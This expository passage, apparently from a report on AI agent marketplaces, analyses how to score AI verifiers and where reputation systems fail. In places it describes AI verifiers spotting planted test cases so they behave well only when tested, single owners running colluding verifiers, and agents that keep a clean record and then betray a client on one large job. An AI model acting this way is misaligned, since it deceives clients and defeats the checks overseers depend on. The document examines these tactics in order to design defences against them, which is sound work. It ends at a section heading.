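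The prompt can change these error rates a great deal. *UDHRBench* (2026) tested several models on detecting answers that violated human rights. One judge, Fanar, missed fourteen to twenty violations for every acceptable answer it wrongly flagged, but only about five once its prompt included worked examples. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept the answers fixed and changed only how many of the examples in the prompt showed an acceptance. A prompt full of acceptances made the judge so lenient that the measured accuracy of the system under test rose by 26.8 percentage points on one benchmark and 15.6 on another. A prompt full of rejections had no comparable effect, though the experiment tried only one such set of examples per benchmark. A balanced accuracy therefore applies only to a model with a particular prompt, and an operator who edits the prompt needs to measure it again.

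### The argument for balanced accuracy

The fullest case for using this measure on AI judges is a position paper from December 2025 by researchers at Meta. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, start from what developers usually want from a judge, which is to compare language models by how often they do something, such as break a safety rule. In the terms used here, let *x* be the true share of an agent's work that is bad. The verifier rejects a share *y*, made up of the bad work it catches and the good work it wrongly rejects:

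*y* = sensitivity × *x* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *x*)

Suppose 5% of one agent's work is bad and 15% of another's. The selective verifier rejects 13.5% of the first agent's submissions and 20.5% of the second's, so the true gap of ten points shrinks to seven. A verifier multiplies the gap by its J, which is 0.70 in this case. A verifier that approves everything has a J of 0 and makes the two agents look identical. Any agent score that a marketplace computes from verdicts reflects the reduced gap, not the true one.

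If the marketplace knows the verifier's error rates, it can undo the distortion. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a standard correction from epidemiology:

true share of good work = (share approved + sensitivity − 1)/J

For the agent with 5% bad work, the selective verifier approves 86.5%, and (0.865 + 0.80 − 1)/0.70 recovers the 0.95 share of good work. But dividing by a small J magnifies errors in the approval rate. With a J of 0.1, an error of one percentage point in that rate becomes an error of ten points in the result.

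Collot and colleagues want a judge score that doesn't depend on how common bad work is, treats both classes alike, and keeps its meaning when somebody swaps the labels "positive" and "negative". They find that the usual measures fail at least one of these tests. The two verifiers from the example show how:

| | Approves everything | Selective verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.895 |
| F1, bad work as positive class | 0 | 0.43 |
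| F1, good work as positive class | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.39 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.85 |

Precision is the share of positive verdicts that are right. For the selective verifier's rejections it is 40/135, or 0.30, but it would be 0.89 if half of the work were bad. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity (or "recall"), and it ignores true negatives. As a result, the selective verifier scores best in the table if bad work is the positive class, but blanket approval does if good work is. Macro-F1, the average of the two F1 scores, doesn't depend on which class is positive, but it still changes with the share of bad work.

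Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what two raters would reach by chance. Collot and colleagues object that it was designed for comparing two fallible raters, whereas a judge should be scored against the truth. Kappa also falls when one class is rare. With the same error rates, the selective verifier's kappa is 0.70 when half of the work is bad but 0.39 when 5% is.

### What the tests of the argument found

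Collot and colleagues support their argument with two comparisons of real judges on proprietary data. In one, 83 of 1,000 responses broke a safety rule. Judge A caught 63 of them and wrongly flagged 133 other responses, while judge B caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. B scores higher on accuracy, F1 and macro-F1, but A scores higher on balanced accuracy, by 0.81 to 0.75, and Collot and colleagues treat A as the correct choice. The example illustrates their position more than it tests it. Judge A catches 16 more violations but raises 64 more false alarms, so anyone who considers a missed violation less than four times as bad as a false alarm should prefer B.

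In the other comparison, among 1,000 responses with 200 violations, judge A caught 50 and wrongly flagged 20, while judge B caught 40 and flagged nothing wrongly. A has slightly higher balanced accuracy, 0.61 to 0.60. But J reflects only the size of the gap a judge will report between two models, not the random noise around it, which is smaller for B. If the true violation rates of two models are 20% and 30% and each judge sees 200 responses from each, the expected gap is 0.92 standard errors with judge B and 0.82 with judge A. Despite its lower score, judge B is therefore slightly better at comparing models, the task for which the paper recommends J.

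Their simulation is stronger evidence because it measures success at that task directly. Each of its 100,000 rounds had three judges with random error rates and five models with violation rates between 1% and 50%. The simulation checked which judge ranked the models best, and whether that judge also scored highest on each measure when tested on a separate set of labelled cases. Choosing the judge with the highest balanced accuracy found the best one 75.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% for macro-F1, 67.5% for accuracy, 61.7% for F1 and a third for a random choice. When violations were very rare, accuracy did worst.

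The ranking of the four measures is probably reliable. The exact percentages may not carry over to real judges, because the error rates were completely random, which made half of the simulated judges worse than guessing. The main text lists sample sizes of 200 responses per model and 800 labelled cases, but the appendix lists 2,000 of each.

### Replies from 2026

Norman and colleagues recommend a different headline figure, Cohen's kappa. Their complaint is about raw agreement, which judge benchmarks usually report. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of paired answers with human preferences, a judge that agreed with people 85% of the time had a kappa of only about 0.48. (Chance alone doesn't explain a gap that large. With two equally common answers, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70, and the rest probably comes from ties, which the raw figure leaves out.)

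This conflicts less with the December paper than it seems to, because Norman and colleagues mostly studied judges that choose between two answers. A tester can shuffle the order of the answers so that each position is right half the time, and Collot and colleagues accept plain accuracy for such comparisons. Balanced accuracy is the better measure for a verifier that approves or rejects single submissions when most of them are good.

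In the same study, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, so a verifier's score on one kind of work can be a poor guide to its score on another. Consistency alone doesn't show that a verifier is good either, because two judges each gave almost the same verdict every time they saw the same pair of answers, yet clearly favoured answers in a particular position.

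Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, agrees that J is the right summary of a judge but challenges the assumption that a judge makes the same kinds of error on different agents. Comparing two agents through J depends on this assumption. Fiedler had Gemma 4 31B mark two smaller models' answers to biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma 4's J was 0.528 (95% interval 0.415 to 0.639) on Qwen 2.5's answers and 0.181 (0.027 to 0.340) on Gemma 3's.

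Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 11.5 points behind. The standard correction, which used one set of error rates for both models, put it 21.8 points behind. On mathematics questions, the same judge's J was nearly equal for both models, at 0.642 and 0.671. Collot and colleagues list the assumption of shared error rates among their limitations, and *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) points out that epidemiologists have known about the problem for decades. Fiedler advises publishing both error rates as well as J, each with an interval, and checking them separately for each model under comparison. A marketplace could do the same for each agent whose work a verifier judges often.

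### How certain the score is

A balanced accuracy of 0.85 is an estimate from a sample. Its standard error, the typical distance between such an estimate and the true value, is

½ × √[sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/*n*(bad) + specificity × (1 − specificity)/*n*(good)]

where *n*(bad) and *n*(good) are the numbers of bad and good submissions. For the selective verifier this gives

½ × √[0.80 × 0.20/50 + 0.90 × 0.10/950] = ½ × √[0.00320 + 0.00009] = 0.029

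The true balanced accuracy therefore plausibly lies between about 0.79 and 0.91. The 50 bad submissions contribute 97% of the variance. Ten times as many good submissions would reduce the standard error only from 0.0287 to 0.0283, while 50 more bad ones would reduce it to 0.021. A test of the same total size, with 500 good and 500 bad submissions, would reduce it to 0.011. A marketplace that wants to measure its verifiers accurately should therefore focus on collecting known bad cases. In the simulations by Collot and colleagues, extra labels stopped helping much after the first one or two thousand.

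The formula is unreliable when there are very few bad cases, because it relies on an approximation that needs a reasonable number of cases in each class, according to *Affective Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2020). If a verifier has rejected all five bad submissions it has received, its measured sensitivity is 1, and the formula assigns no uncertainty to that value. But a verifier that catches only 55% of bad work would still catch five out of five about one time in twenty. The formula also assumes that cases are independent, but fifty bad submissions that all use the same trick are much closer to one piece of evidence than to fifty.

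### When the two errors cost different amounts

Balanced accuracy gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, whatever the two kinds of error cost. Consider a strict verifier with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.75, and a lenient one with 0.75 and 0.95. Both have a balanced accuracy of 0.85. Suppose 5% of the work is bad, a missed bad submission costs the client $1,000, and a wrongful rejection costs $10. The expected losses per case are:

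strict: 0.05 × 0.05 × $1,000 + 0.95 × 0.25 × $10 = $4.88

lenient: 0.05 × 0.25 × $1,000 + 0.95 × 0.05 × $10 = $12.98

The two verifiers have the same balanced accuracy, but the lenient one leads to a loss more than two and a half times as large. Accuracy would be even more misleading here, because it rates the lenient verifier at 94% and the strict one at 76%. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking mathematical proofs, also reports the harmonic mean of the two rates, which is lower when the rates are far apart and is 0 for a verifier that approves everything. But the strict and lenient verifiers have the same harmonic mean too, 0.84.

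Weighting the two rates equally usually means weighting individual mistakes unequally. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, showed that J implicitly weights a miss relative to a false alarm, and that this weight depends on how common the condition is. If 25% of patients are ill, J treats one missed patient as being as bad as three false alarms. With 5% bad work, one miss counts as much as 19 wrongful rejections (0.95/0.05). The strict verifier wins in the example because the real ratio there is 100. At a ratio of 19 the two verifiers would do equally well, and below that the lenient one would do better.

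Youden wrote that his index treats the two errors as equally undesirable, but Smits found that this holds only when half of the cases are positive. The measured score doesn't depend on how common bad work is, but the implied trade-off between the errors does. When 1% of work is bad, missing one bad piece counts as much as 99 wrongful rejections. Smits doubts that anybody's real preferences shift in this way. Accuracy also has an implicit weighting, in which both errors are always equally bad.

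The most direct remedy is to score verifiers by expected loss, as in the calculation above. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, shows that accuracy and balanced accuracy are both special cases of it, with particular costs built in. Since a loss in dollars is hard to interpret alone, Ferrer divides it by the loss from the best fixed decision. In the example, approving everything would cost $50 per case and rejecting everything $9.50, so the strict verifier scores 4.88/9.50 = 0.51 and the lenient one 1.37. Any value above 1 means that the client would lose less by ignoring the verifier. (The $9.50 is a little artificial, since agents would soon stop working for a client who rejected everything.)

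Clients who prefer a score where higher is better can use a weighted version of balanced accuracy:

weighted score = *w* × sensitivity + (1 − *w*) × specificity

*w* is the share of the worst possible loss that comes from misses, here 50/(50 + 9.50) = 0.84. With this weight, the strict verifier scores 0.92 and the lenient one 0.78. This measure is equivalent to the weighted accuracy in *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025). Ordinary balanced accuracy is the case where *w* is 0.5.

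All these alternatives require somebody to estimate how bad each kind of error is. Here the client needs to know whether a miss is worse than 19 wrongful rejections, so a rough sense of which error is worse would not be enough, although Smits argues that it is. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) gives a realistic range for syphilis testing, where a missed case is 10 to 100 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. A client with a range that wide could not choose between the strict and the lenient verifier.

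Clients also differ in how much a miss harms them, so no single weight suits a whole market. Collot and colleagues prefer one number because a pair of rates can leave it unclear which judge is better. Publishing both rates seems better for a public registry, because clients can combine them with their own figures to calculate their expected loss. They can't recover the two rates from a balanced accuracy of 0.85.

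### Valuable cases and easy cases

Even when the costs are right, these formulas apply the same average cost to every miss. Suppose a verifier meets 50 bad submissions, 49 of them worth $20 each and one worth $15,000. It rejects all the small ones and approves the large one, either by mistake or because somebody paid for the verdict. Its sensitivity is 49/50, or 0.98, but it has prevented only $980 of the $15,980 clients could have lost, or 6%.

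A marketplace could publish this value-weighted sensitivity next to the ordinary one. However, the weighted figure would be very uncertain because it depends almost entirely on one verdict. It would also have been 100% until the large job arrived.

Balanced accuracy corrects for the share of bad cases a verifier sees but not for how hard they are, so a verifier that chooses its own cases can also raise its score by choosing easy ones. If half of all bad submissions fail to run and the other half contain subtle errors, a verifier that catches 98% of the obvious failures but only 40% of the subtle errors has a sensitivity of 0.69. If it then accepts only the kinds of job where one bad submission in ten is subtle, its sensitivity rises to 0.92, although it has become no better at checking work.

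*VerifierBench* (2026), which tests programs that check the work of AI agents, counts a missing or unusable verdict as a case that earns no credit, so a verifier can't improve its score by withholding a verdict when it is unsure. This rule covers only cases the verifier has already received. If verifiers can turn down jobs beforehand, the marketplace would have to assign at least some cases at random and compute the score from those.

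## Finding the correct answers to score verifiers against

Balanced accuracy compares verdicts with right answers, but clients hire verifiers because right answers are hard to get. A marketplace that could look up the right answer to every job would not need verifiers. In practice, marketplaces have to rely on right answers to a few jobs, answers that arrive late, or a substitute such as other verifiers' opinions.

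### Planted cases

A planted case is a test item with a known answer, mixed unmarked into a verifier's normal work. Crowdsourcing platforms, which pay many people small sums to label data, call them gold questions. Because the marketplace already knows the answer, it can score the verdict as soon as it arrives. It can also plant as many bad cases as it likes. If 5% of real work is bad, a verifier has to judge about 1,000 real jobs to see 50 bad submissions. The marketplace could plant 50 instead.

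An expert has to spend time preparing each case, and the client pays the verifier's fee for judging a case whose answer is already known. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, point out that the set should be small because it is expensive, but large enough that workers don't meet the same question repeatedly and recognise it.

They then show how workers could exploit a small set of planted questions. Each worker installs a browser plug-in that sends a fingerprint of every question to a shared server, which counts how often each one appears. In a typical job, the platform shows 2,000 real questions to three workers each and draws its planted questions from a pool of 100. If fifty workers each see ten planted questions, each planted question has appeared five times on average, while no real question has appeared more than three times.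 The fingerprints also match near-copies, so automatically making small changes to the planted questions gives little protection.

Checco and colleagues simulated the attack on the logs of a real labelling job. When planted questions were scarce, or few workers judged each real question, workers who took care only on the flagged questions could finish in about a fifth of the original time. Their average accuracy on planted questions stayed above the platform's 70% rejection threshold. The simulation assumed every worker took part, and the time saved would be negligible if only a tenth did. Real workers who tried the tool spent more time on flagged questions but didn't neglect the others.

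One owner running AI verifiers on fifty accounts could pool the same information without recruiting anybody. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing*, a 2022 survey, notes that owners of fake accounts may identify planted tasks and behave well on them. A verifier that can identify planted tasks could have a measured sensitivity of 1 while approving every bad submission that isn't a test.

A planted case in an agent marketplace also needs a client, an agent and money in escrow. On a public blockchain, a verifier can look up the client's address and may find that it has no history or that the marketplace funded it.

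Planted cases can also miss dishonesty that depends on a job's price. If every planted case is a $20 job, a verifier that judges honestly below $1,000 and sells its verdicts above that will pass every test, even if it can't tell which jobs are planted. To test it on a $15,000 job, the marketplace would have to lock up $15,000, although it would get the money back if it controlled both sides of the deal.

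Even perfectly disguised planted cases are much better at measuring competence than at detecting bribery, unless the tester also offers bribes. A verifier that has agreed to approve a particular agent's work knows that this agent's submissions are not planted, and it can judge everything else honestly.

### Random rechecks by a stronger verifier

A recheck uses a real job. After the verifier gives its verdict, the marketplace decides at random whether to send the same submission to a stronger verifier, such as a human expert or a more expensive model. Because this decision comes after the verdict, the verifier can't recognise a recheck in advance, and its secret partner's submissions are as likely to be picked as any others.

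Let *p* be the share of verdicts that the marketplace rechecks. A dishonest verdict escapes with probability 1 − *p*. If the marketplace draws each one independently, *k* dishonest verdicts all escape with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 5%, the chance of catching a verifier at least once is 40% after ten dishonest verdicts and about 92% after 50. But a verifier that waits for one $15,000 job and cheats only on that job has a 95% chance of going undetected. To catch a single dishonest verdict 95% of the time, the marketplace would have to recheck 95% of all jobs.

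The formula assumes that the stronger verifier is always right. If it recognises only 80% of dishonest verdicts, the effective rate falls from 5% to 4%, and the chance after 50 verdicts drops to 87%. A disagreement is also weak evidence of dishonesty. The selective verifier in the earlier example honestly misses one bad submission in five, so one bribed approval looks like an ordinary mistake.

If a normal verdict costs $2 and a recheck $40, rechecking 5% of jobs doubles the total cost of verification. It also finds few bad submissions, because out of 1,000 jobs the marketplace would recheck about 50 and find two or three bad ones. It would need about 20,000 jobs to collect 50 bad submissions. A recheck may take hours or days, and the escrow may have paid out by then. A dishonest verifier's best hope is to predict which jobs will be rechecked or to bribe the stronger verifier as well.

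### Re-running the work

Sometimes the marketplace can repeat the job, for example by running the tests again or redoing a calculation. This uses about as much computing as the original run and usually takes minutes or hours.

Rerunning a task to check a verifier's verdict works only if the result is reproducible. A language model that writes the same report twice will usually produce two different texts, so a mismatch is weak evidence of an error. A match can also be misleading. If a coding agent writes a patch that passes the known tests but fails on other inputs, the verifier that approved it will look right every time the marketplace runs those tests.

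### Later outcomes and appeals

The marketplace can get some correct answers with almost no effort by waiting. For example, a patch that a verifier approved may crash three months later. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) uses this kind of evidence in its proposed rules for how AI agents vote on what enters a shared knowledge base. If the group accepts an item and later retracts it after a dispute, everyone who approved it loses a lot of reputation. Johnson calls this the system's strongest correction signal.

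The delay gives a dishonest verifier time to leave. At 20 verdicts a day, it will have given 1,800 before the first 90-day outcome arrives. Outcomes also usually reveal only one of the two kinds of error that count toward a verifier's score. Clients use the work it approves, so they eventually see the defects it missed, but nobody uses the work it rejects, so its wrongful rejections usually stay hidden. Even when approved work crashes, the cause may be something other than a defect the verifier missed.

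Appeals are faster, and the marketplace pays only for disputed verdicts. In Johnson's protocol, a new panel that excludes the original reviewers hears the dispute, and more of its members must take part than in the first vote. A challenger gains reputation if the appeal succeeds and loses some if it fails, which discourages frivolous appeals. Johnson's simulations didn't test the limits on repeated disputes because no agent reached them.

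The appealed verdicts are a biased sample. An agent that loses its fee will appeal, but a client who receives a subtly faulty patch may not know there is anything to appeal. If the agent and the verifier are colluding, only the client has a reason to appeal. A verifier can therefore avoid most appeals by approving nearly everything.

### Agreement with other verifiers

The easiest substitute for a correct answer is the majority verdict. Several verifiers judge the same submission, and each gains reputation if its verdict matches the majority's. The result is available immediately and requires only the extra verdicts. If five verifiers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time.

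If all five verifiers run on the same model and make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, but each has a perfect agreement score. Scoring by agreement can also penalize the best verifier. In the earlier experiment with 14 AI judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected far more of the invalid feedback than the majority did. An agreement score would have marked Gemini's correct answers as wrong on at least 34% of the invalid items.

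Verifiers may also start to predict the majority instead of judging the work. *AVeCQ* (2023), a design for anonymous crowdsourcing, acknowledges that workers whose pay depends on the final answer may misreport to try to guess it. The usual ways to avoid this are to pay everyone the same or use only tasks whose true answer is public.

Johnson's protocol is a recent attempt to make agreement work for AI agents. Reviewers vote for or against an item, and the protocol weights each vote by a reputation that combines the beta formula with EigenTrust. Reviewers gain reputation when they vote with the final decision and lose it when they vote against it. Honest reviewers should end up with more weight, which should improve the decisions and reward honest reviewers further.

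This works only if honest reviewers already hold most of the weight. Johnson calls the argument "circular" because it assumes an honest weighted majority in order to conclude that the system strengthens one. Johnson therefore claims only that the rules can preserve an existing honest majority, and warns that a minority of malicious agents with high enough reputations could prevent honest agents from ever outweighing them. Verifiers that had behaved well for a long time before defecting would have such reputations.

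Johnson simulated 100 agents judging 1,000 items, with five reviewers per item. In the milder scenario 40% of the agents were honest, and in the harsher one 25%. The others included agents that approved everything, agents that copied the most reputable voter, and a few that built trust and then exploited it. The measure was the share of accepted items that were really good:

| | 40% honest | 25% honest |
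|---|---|---|
| Full protocol | 0.826 | 0.807 |
| Without reputation weights | 0.794 | 0.738 |
| Without hiding votes until everyone has voted | 0.744 | 0.721 |
| Simple majority vote | 0.791 | 0.740 |

Reputation weights helped, especially in the harsher scenario, but hiding the votes helped more. The protocol probably survived with only 25% honest agents because the other 75% did not vote as a bloc. The honest agents in the simulation voted according to each item's true quality, so it did not test the most worrying case for AI verifiers, where honest reviewers share a blind spot. Johnson accepts that if all agents use the same model, its biases will pass review regardless of the protocol.

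### Paying verifiers to report honestly

When bad work is rare, rewarding agreement can also encourage verifiers to approve work they judge faulty. Suppose two verifiers err independently, each with the selective verifier's sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.90, and 5% of the work is bad. If one judges a submission faulty, the submission is still probably good, so the other will reject it only 31% of the time. If the marketplace pays $1 for any match, the first verifier earns $0.31 on average by rejecting the submission and $0.69 by approving it.

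Peer prediction tries to repair this by paying for a report according to how well it predicts somebody else's report. Jurca (2007), in *Truthful Reputation Mechanisms for Online Systems*, credits Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser with first adapting the idea to online feedback. A verifier that finds a fault should raise its estimate that the other will reject from 13.5% to 31%. The marketplace can use that shift by paying more for the rarer match, say $1 for two approvals, $4 for two rejections and nothing for a mismatch. The first verifier's expected payment is then:

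| | Reports "approve" | Reports "reject" |
|---|---|---|
| Found no fault | 0.89 × $1 = $0.89 | 0.11 × $4 = $0.43 |
| Found a fault | 0.69 × $1 = $0.69 | 0.31 × $4 = $1.23 |

Honesty now pays best in both rows if the other verifier is honest. This makes honest reporting a Nash equilibrium, meaning nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour. To set the payments, the marketplace needs to know roughly how common bad work is and how often verifiers err. Here, any payment between about $2.25 and $8.25 for two rejections would work.

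Jurca and Faltings, in *An Incentive Compatible Reputation Mechanism*, proposed a simpler rule for clients who report on agents. A broker pays for a report only if it matches the next client's report on the same agent. Honest reporting is an equilibrium if the agent is more likely than not to repeat its last action, whether that was good or bad. Honesty remains the better choice as long as fewer than half the reports are false. In a simulation with 5,000 agents, a fifth lied either always or half the time, and these liars eventually ran out of the currency they needed to buy reputation information.

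That condition fails for an agent that does 300 honest jobs, steals $15,000 and then goes back to small jobs. The next client truthfully reports good service, so the victim's truthful complaint earns nothing. Jurca and Faltings noted that their scheme did not stop an agent from cooperating in many small deals and then cheating in a very large one.

In a later paper, *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms*, Jurca and Faltings (2007) explain that such payments may fail whenever a provider can choose how hard to work for each client, because one client's experience then reveals little about another's. Their alternative first lets the provider admit a failure and refund the client. If the provider instead claims good service and the client disagrees, the provider's reputation suffers and the client pays a small fine. This relies on repeat customers, some of whom may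 tolerate occasional cheating to avoid the fine. Verifiers' reports are easier to compare than clients' because two verifiers can examine the same submission.

### When everyone gives the same answer

Honest reporting is rarely the only equilibrium. In the example above, both verifiers could reject everything without looking and collect $4 each time, or approve everything and collect $1. Honest work earns them only $0.94 on average, and they have to do the checking. If both always reject, or both always approve, neither would gain by changing strategy alone.

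Jurca proves that this problem is general. When there are two possible answers and each report is compared with one other, any payment scheme that makes honesty an equilibrium also makes it an equilibrium for everyone to always give the positive answer, or for everyone to always give the negative one. At least one of these pays more than honesty. In Jurca's example, clients who rate a plumber honestly earn 6.6% of the price of the job on average, but they earn 8.2% or 8.5% if they all give the same answer. Two copies of a lenient AI verifier could drift into approving everything without conspiring.

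Jurca shows that comparing each report with several others doesn't help by itself, because the cheapest such scheme pays only when all the reports agree. Adding conditions against particular kinds of collusion can help if, for instance, some reporters remain honest. But no payment scheme works if all reporters collude and can share the proceeds, as when one owner controls every verifier on a job, because they will choose whatever reports earn the most in total.

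Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, object that traditional schemes make honesty best only on average. A verifier that only needs to stay above a reputation threshold cares more about the chance of falling below it. Under their scheme for two-valued judgements, honesty gives at least as good a chance as lying of reaching any given score. Yu (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, proves a similar result for rankings under a broad class of statistical models. These guarantees deal with a verifier's attitude to risk, but they don't remove the danger of one owner controlling all the reports.

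Peer prediction may also suit language models less than people. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses it to evaluate and train them, and proves that honesty is approximately an equilibrium when the numbers involved are large. But the proof assumes that the experts' prior beliefs are independent draws from a common distribution. Johnson doubts that assumptions of this kind hold for agents with overlapping training data, though he thinks combining peer prediction with track records is promising.

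The most practical solution is probably to score verifiers partly against known answers. If the marketplace rechecks 5% of verdicts, it will soon expose two verifiers that reject everything, because 95% of their verdicts are wrong. Verifiers that approve everything are harder to punish, because they make fewer mistakes than honest verifiers when only 5% of the work is bad. The fine for approving bad work would therefore have to be more than twice the fine for rejecting good work.

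## How a good record can precede a planned betrayal

Suppose honest and competent verifiers judged the agent's 300 jobs, and the work was as good as the record shows. When the new client decides whether to give the agent control of $15,000, that record is still less useful than it seems.

### What 300 clean jobs rule out

A record without a single failure doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If an agent fails each job independently with probability *r*, its chance of completing *n* jobs without a failure is (1 − *r*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *r* is the rate at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

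(1 − *r*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *r* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it is a good approximation for more than about 30 jobs. For 300 jobs the bound is 1%. An agent with a higher failure rate would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of a clean record. If the client applies the same bound to the new job, the expected loss is at most 1% of $15,000, or $150.

Applying the 1% bound to a new job assumes that the job comes from the same pool as the 300 old ones. An agent might work honestly on any job below $1,000 and steal the money on any job above it. If nobody has offered it a large job, it also has 300 clean jobs out of 300. The 1% bound is correct for its next $20 job but not for the $15,000 job, where the agent will steal the full amount.

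A clean record can even make it slightly more likely that an agent is honest only on small jobs. Imagine a market of 100 agents, of which 80 are honest and never fail, 15 are honest but careless and fail 5% of their jobs, and five are honest only on small jobs. A careless agent has about one chance in five million of completing 300 jobs without a failure, so practically all the agents with clean records are among the other 85. Five of those 85 will steal from the new client. Choosing an agent with a clean record therefore raises the client's risk of theft from 5% to 5.9%. The expected loss from theft is about $880, nearly six times the figure from the rule of three.

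More small jobs don't help. After 3,000 of them the upper bound is 0.1%, but five of the 85 agents will still steal. To get a 1% bound for $15,000 jobs, the client would need to see 300 clean jobs of about that size, so earlier clients would have had to risk a total of $4.5 million. Even then, the agent might be waiting for a larger job.

### The forms of delayed defection

Job size is only one of the ways in which the next job can differ from the previous ones. Each form of delayed defection relies on something that a simple score leaves out:

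| What the agent or its owner does | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|
| Does many small honest jobs, then steals on a large one | The value of each job |
| Defects on many jobs before the first bad rating appears | Jobs that nobody has rated yet |
| Defects just before leaving the market | How much future business the agent still wants |
| Defects, discards the identity and returns under a new one | Who is behind each identity |
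| Alternates good and bad periods | The pattern of failures over time |
| Sells the identity, or replaces the model behind it | Who or what will do the next job |

A client who reads the whole record can sometimes see a large theft coming. A commenter on Schneier on Security's *Selling a Good Reputation on eBay* (2011) assumed a scam whenever a seller with feedback on cheap products suddenly offered an expensive one. A hiring program that looks only at the score can't see such a change. *AgentValve* points out that the score also doesn't limit how much the program may then pay out.

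An agent can defect on many small jobs before the first bad ratings appear, so a limit on the size of any single job would not prevent this kind of betrayal. If clients pay in advance and ratings take 14 days to appear, an agent that accepts ten $20 jobs a day can collect $2,800 from 140 clients, all of whom saw the same spotless record.

An agent that is about to leave has no future business to protect, so even a perfectly accurate score gives it no reason to behave well. *Reward-based Blockchain Infrastructure for 3D IC Supply Chain Provenance*, a 2024 proposal for tracking computer chips, simulated "sleeper agents" that behaved well for 500,000 transactions and badly for the next 500,000. Their scores eventually fell to about the level of participants that had been malicious from the start, and the paper concludes that the strategy has no long-term advantage. That conclusion doesn't extend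 to agents that leave the market, because they only need to cheat during the period before their scores catch up.

An agent that cheats does not always need to discard its identity. Gatta and colleagues distinguish a cheat that starts again under a new identity from one that continues under the old identity with a worse rating. The second is punished less because it keeps its accumulated record. Under the beta formula, the agent scores 0.993 after the $15,000 theft, while a new identity would score 0.5. As long as clients look only at the score, the agent is better off keeping its identity. Starting again becomes attractive once clients or the marketplace connect the theft to the identity and refuse to deal with it.

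An agent can profit from alternating good and bad periods because scores recover. With the forgetting factor of 0.98 used earlier, the score of an agent that steals every 30th job moves between about 0.94 and 0.96 indefinitely. If it normally earns $2 on a $20 job, it makes $78 from every 30 jobs, compared with $60 for an honest agent. Salehi-Abari and White (2010) proved that a cheat can always choose a cycle that exploits four published types of trust model forever. No single cycle works forever against a fifth model, AER, which requires more good deals to regain a given level of trust with every cycle.

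The last form can occur without any intention to cheat. After a sale or a change of model, the 300 clean jobs stay attached to the agent's registry number, but only the jobs done since then are evidence about what the client would hire now. If the change came ten jobs ago, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 26%, even for ordinary $20 jobs.

### Cheating strategies in a simulated market

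Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, tested several of these strategies. They had earlier catalogued such weaknesses in theory, and *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) has since used the same catalogue in a simulated market with language-model sellers. The 2009 experiment used simple programs. In each run, 100 buyers chose among 750 sellers for 1,000 simulated days. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated at random half the time, and a third followed the strategy under test. Buyers paid first and found out 14 days later whether the seller had cheated them. They always reported truthfully, which gave the reputation systems the best possible conditions.

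An honest seller kept $25 of every $100 in sales after paying $75 for the goods. A cheating seller shipped nothing and kept the full $100. The table shows a cheating seller's average profit as a percentage of an honest seller's, so anything above 100% means cheating was more profitable.

| System | How it judges sellers | Random cheating | Honest on small sales, cheats on large ones | Cheats before ratings appear | Cheats under one new identity after another |
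|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta reputation | All buyers' reports, counted equally | 63% | 126% | 59% | 229% |
| TRAVOS | Buyer's own experience, then others' reports | 58% | 225% | 74% | 310% |
| Yu and Singh | As above, with a separate measure of missing evidence | 82% | 200% | 270% | 263% |
| Tran and Cohen | Buyer's own experience only | 122% | 146% | 139% | 5,573% |
| Basic Trunits | Seller must hold enough "trust units" for each sale | 0% | 35% | 101% | 292% |

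Four of the five systems kept sellers who cheated at random from earning more than honest sellers. Kerr and Cohen note that designers usually tested their systems against this kind of cheater, which helps explain why the systems had looked safe.

The sellers who cheated only on large sales did so repeatedly, but kept a minimum ratio of honest to dishonest sales so that their reputation stayed reasonably high. Under the beta system, they sold 20% less than honest sellers but earned 26% more, which implies that about a fifth of their sales by value were thefts. Basic Trunits resisted this strategy because it adjusts a seller's standing in proportion to the value of each sale.

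The beta system did surprisingly well against sellers who were honest for 45 days, cheated for 15 and then opened new accounts. Kerr and Cohen report that the strategy worked the first time, but that buyers then knew enough reliable sellers and stopped trying unknown ones. The percentages in the table cover only days 501 to 1,000, so they leave out that first success, which is almost all that would matter to a cheat who plans to betray the market once and leave.

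The sellers in the last column never made an honest sale, so their cheating was not delayed. The column measures how easily a cheat can start again. These sellers also advertised every product, including ones they could not supply, which made honest sellers harder for buyers to find.

Cheats who ran several strategies at once on different accounts did even better. Although they didn't know which reputation system the market used, they earned 2.9 times as much as honest sellers under the beta system and at least 5.8 times as much under each of the others. Their unsuccessful accounts attracted no buyers.

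The exact multiples depend on the invented market, in which two thirds of the sellers were dishonest in some way and nobody faced legal action or lost a deposit. However, Kerr and Cohen chose the cheats' settings arbitrarily and didn't try to improve them, so a determined cheat could probably have earned more. They also point out that a failed attack shows only that this version didn't work, not that the system is safe.

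### eBay sellers who left
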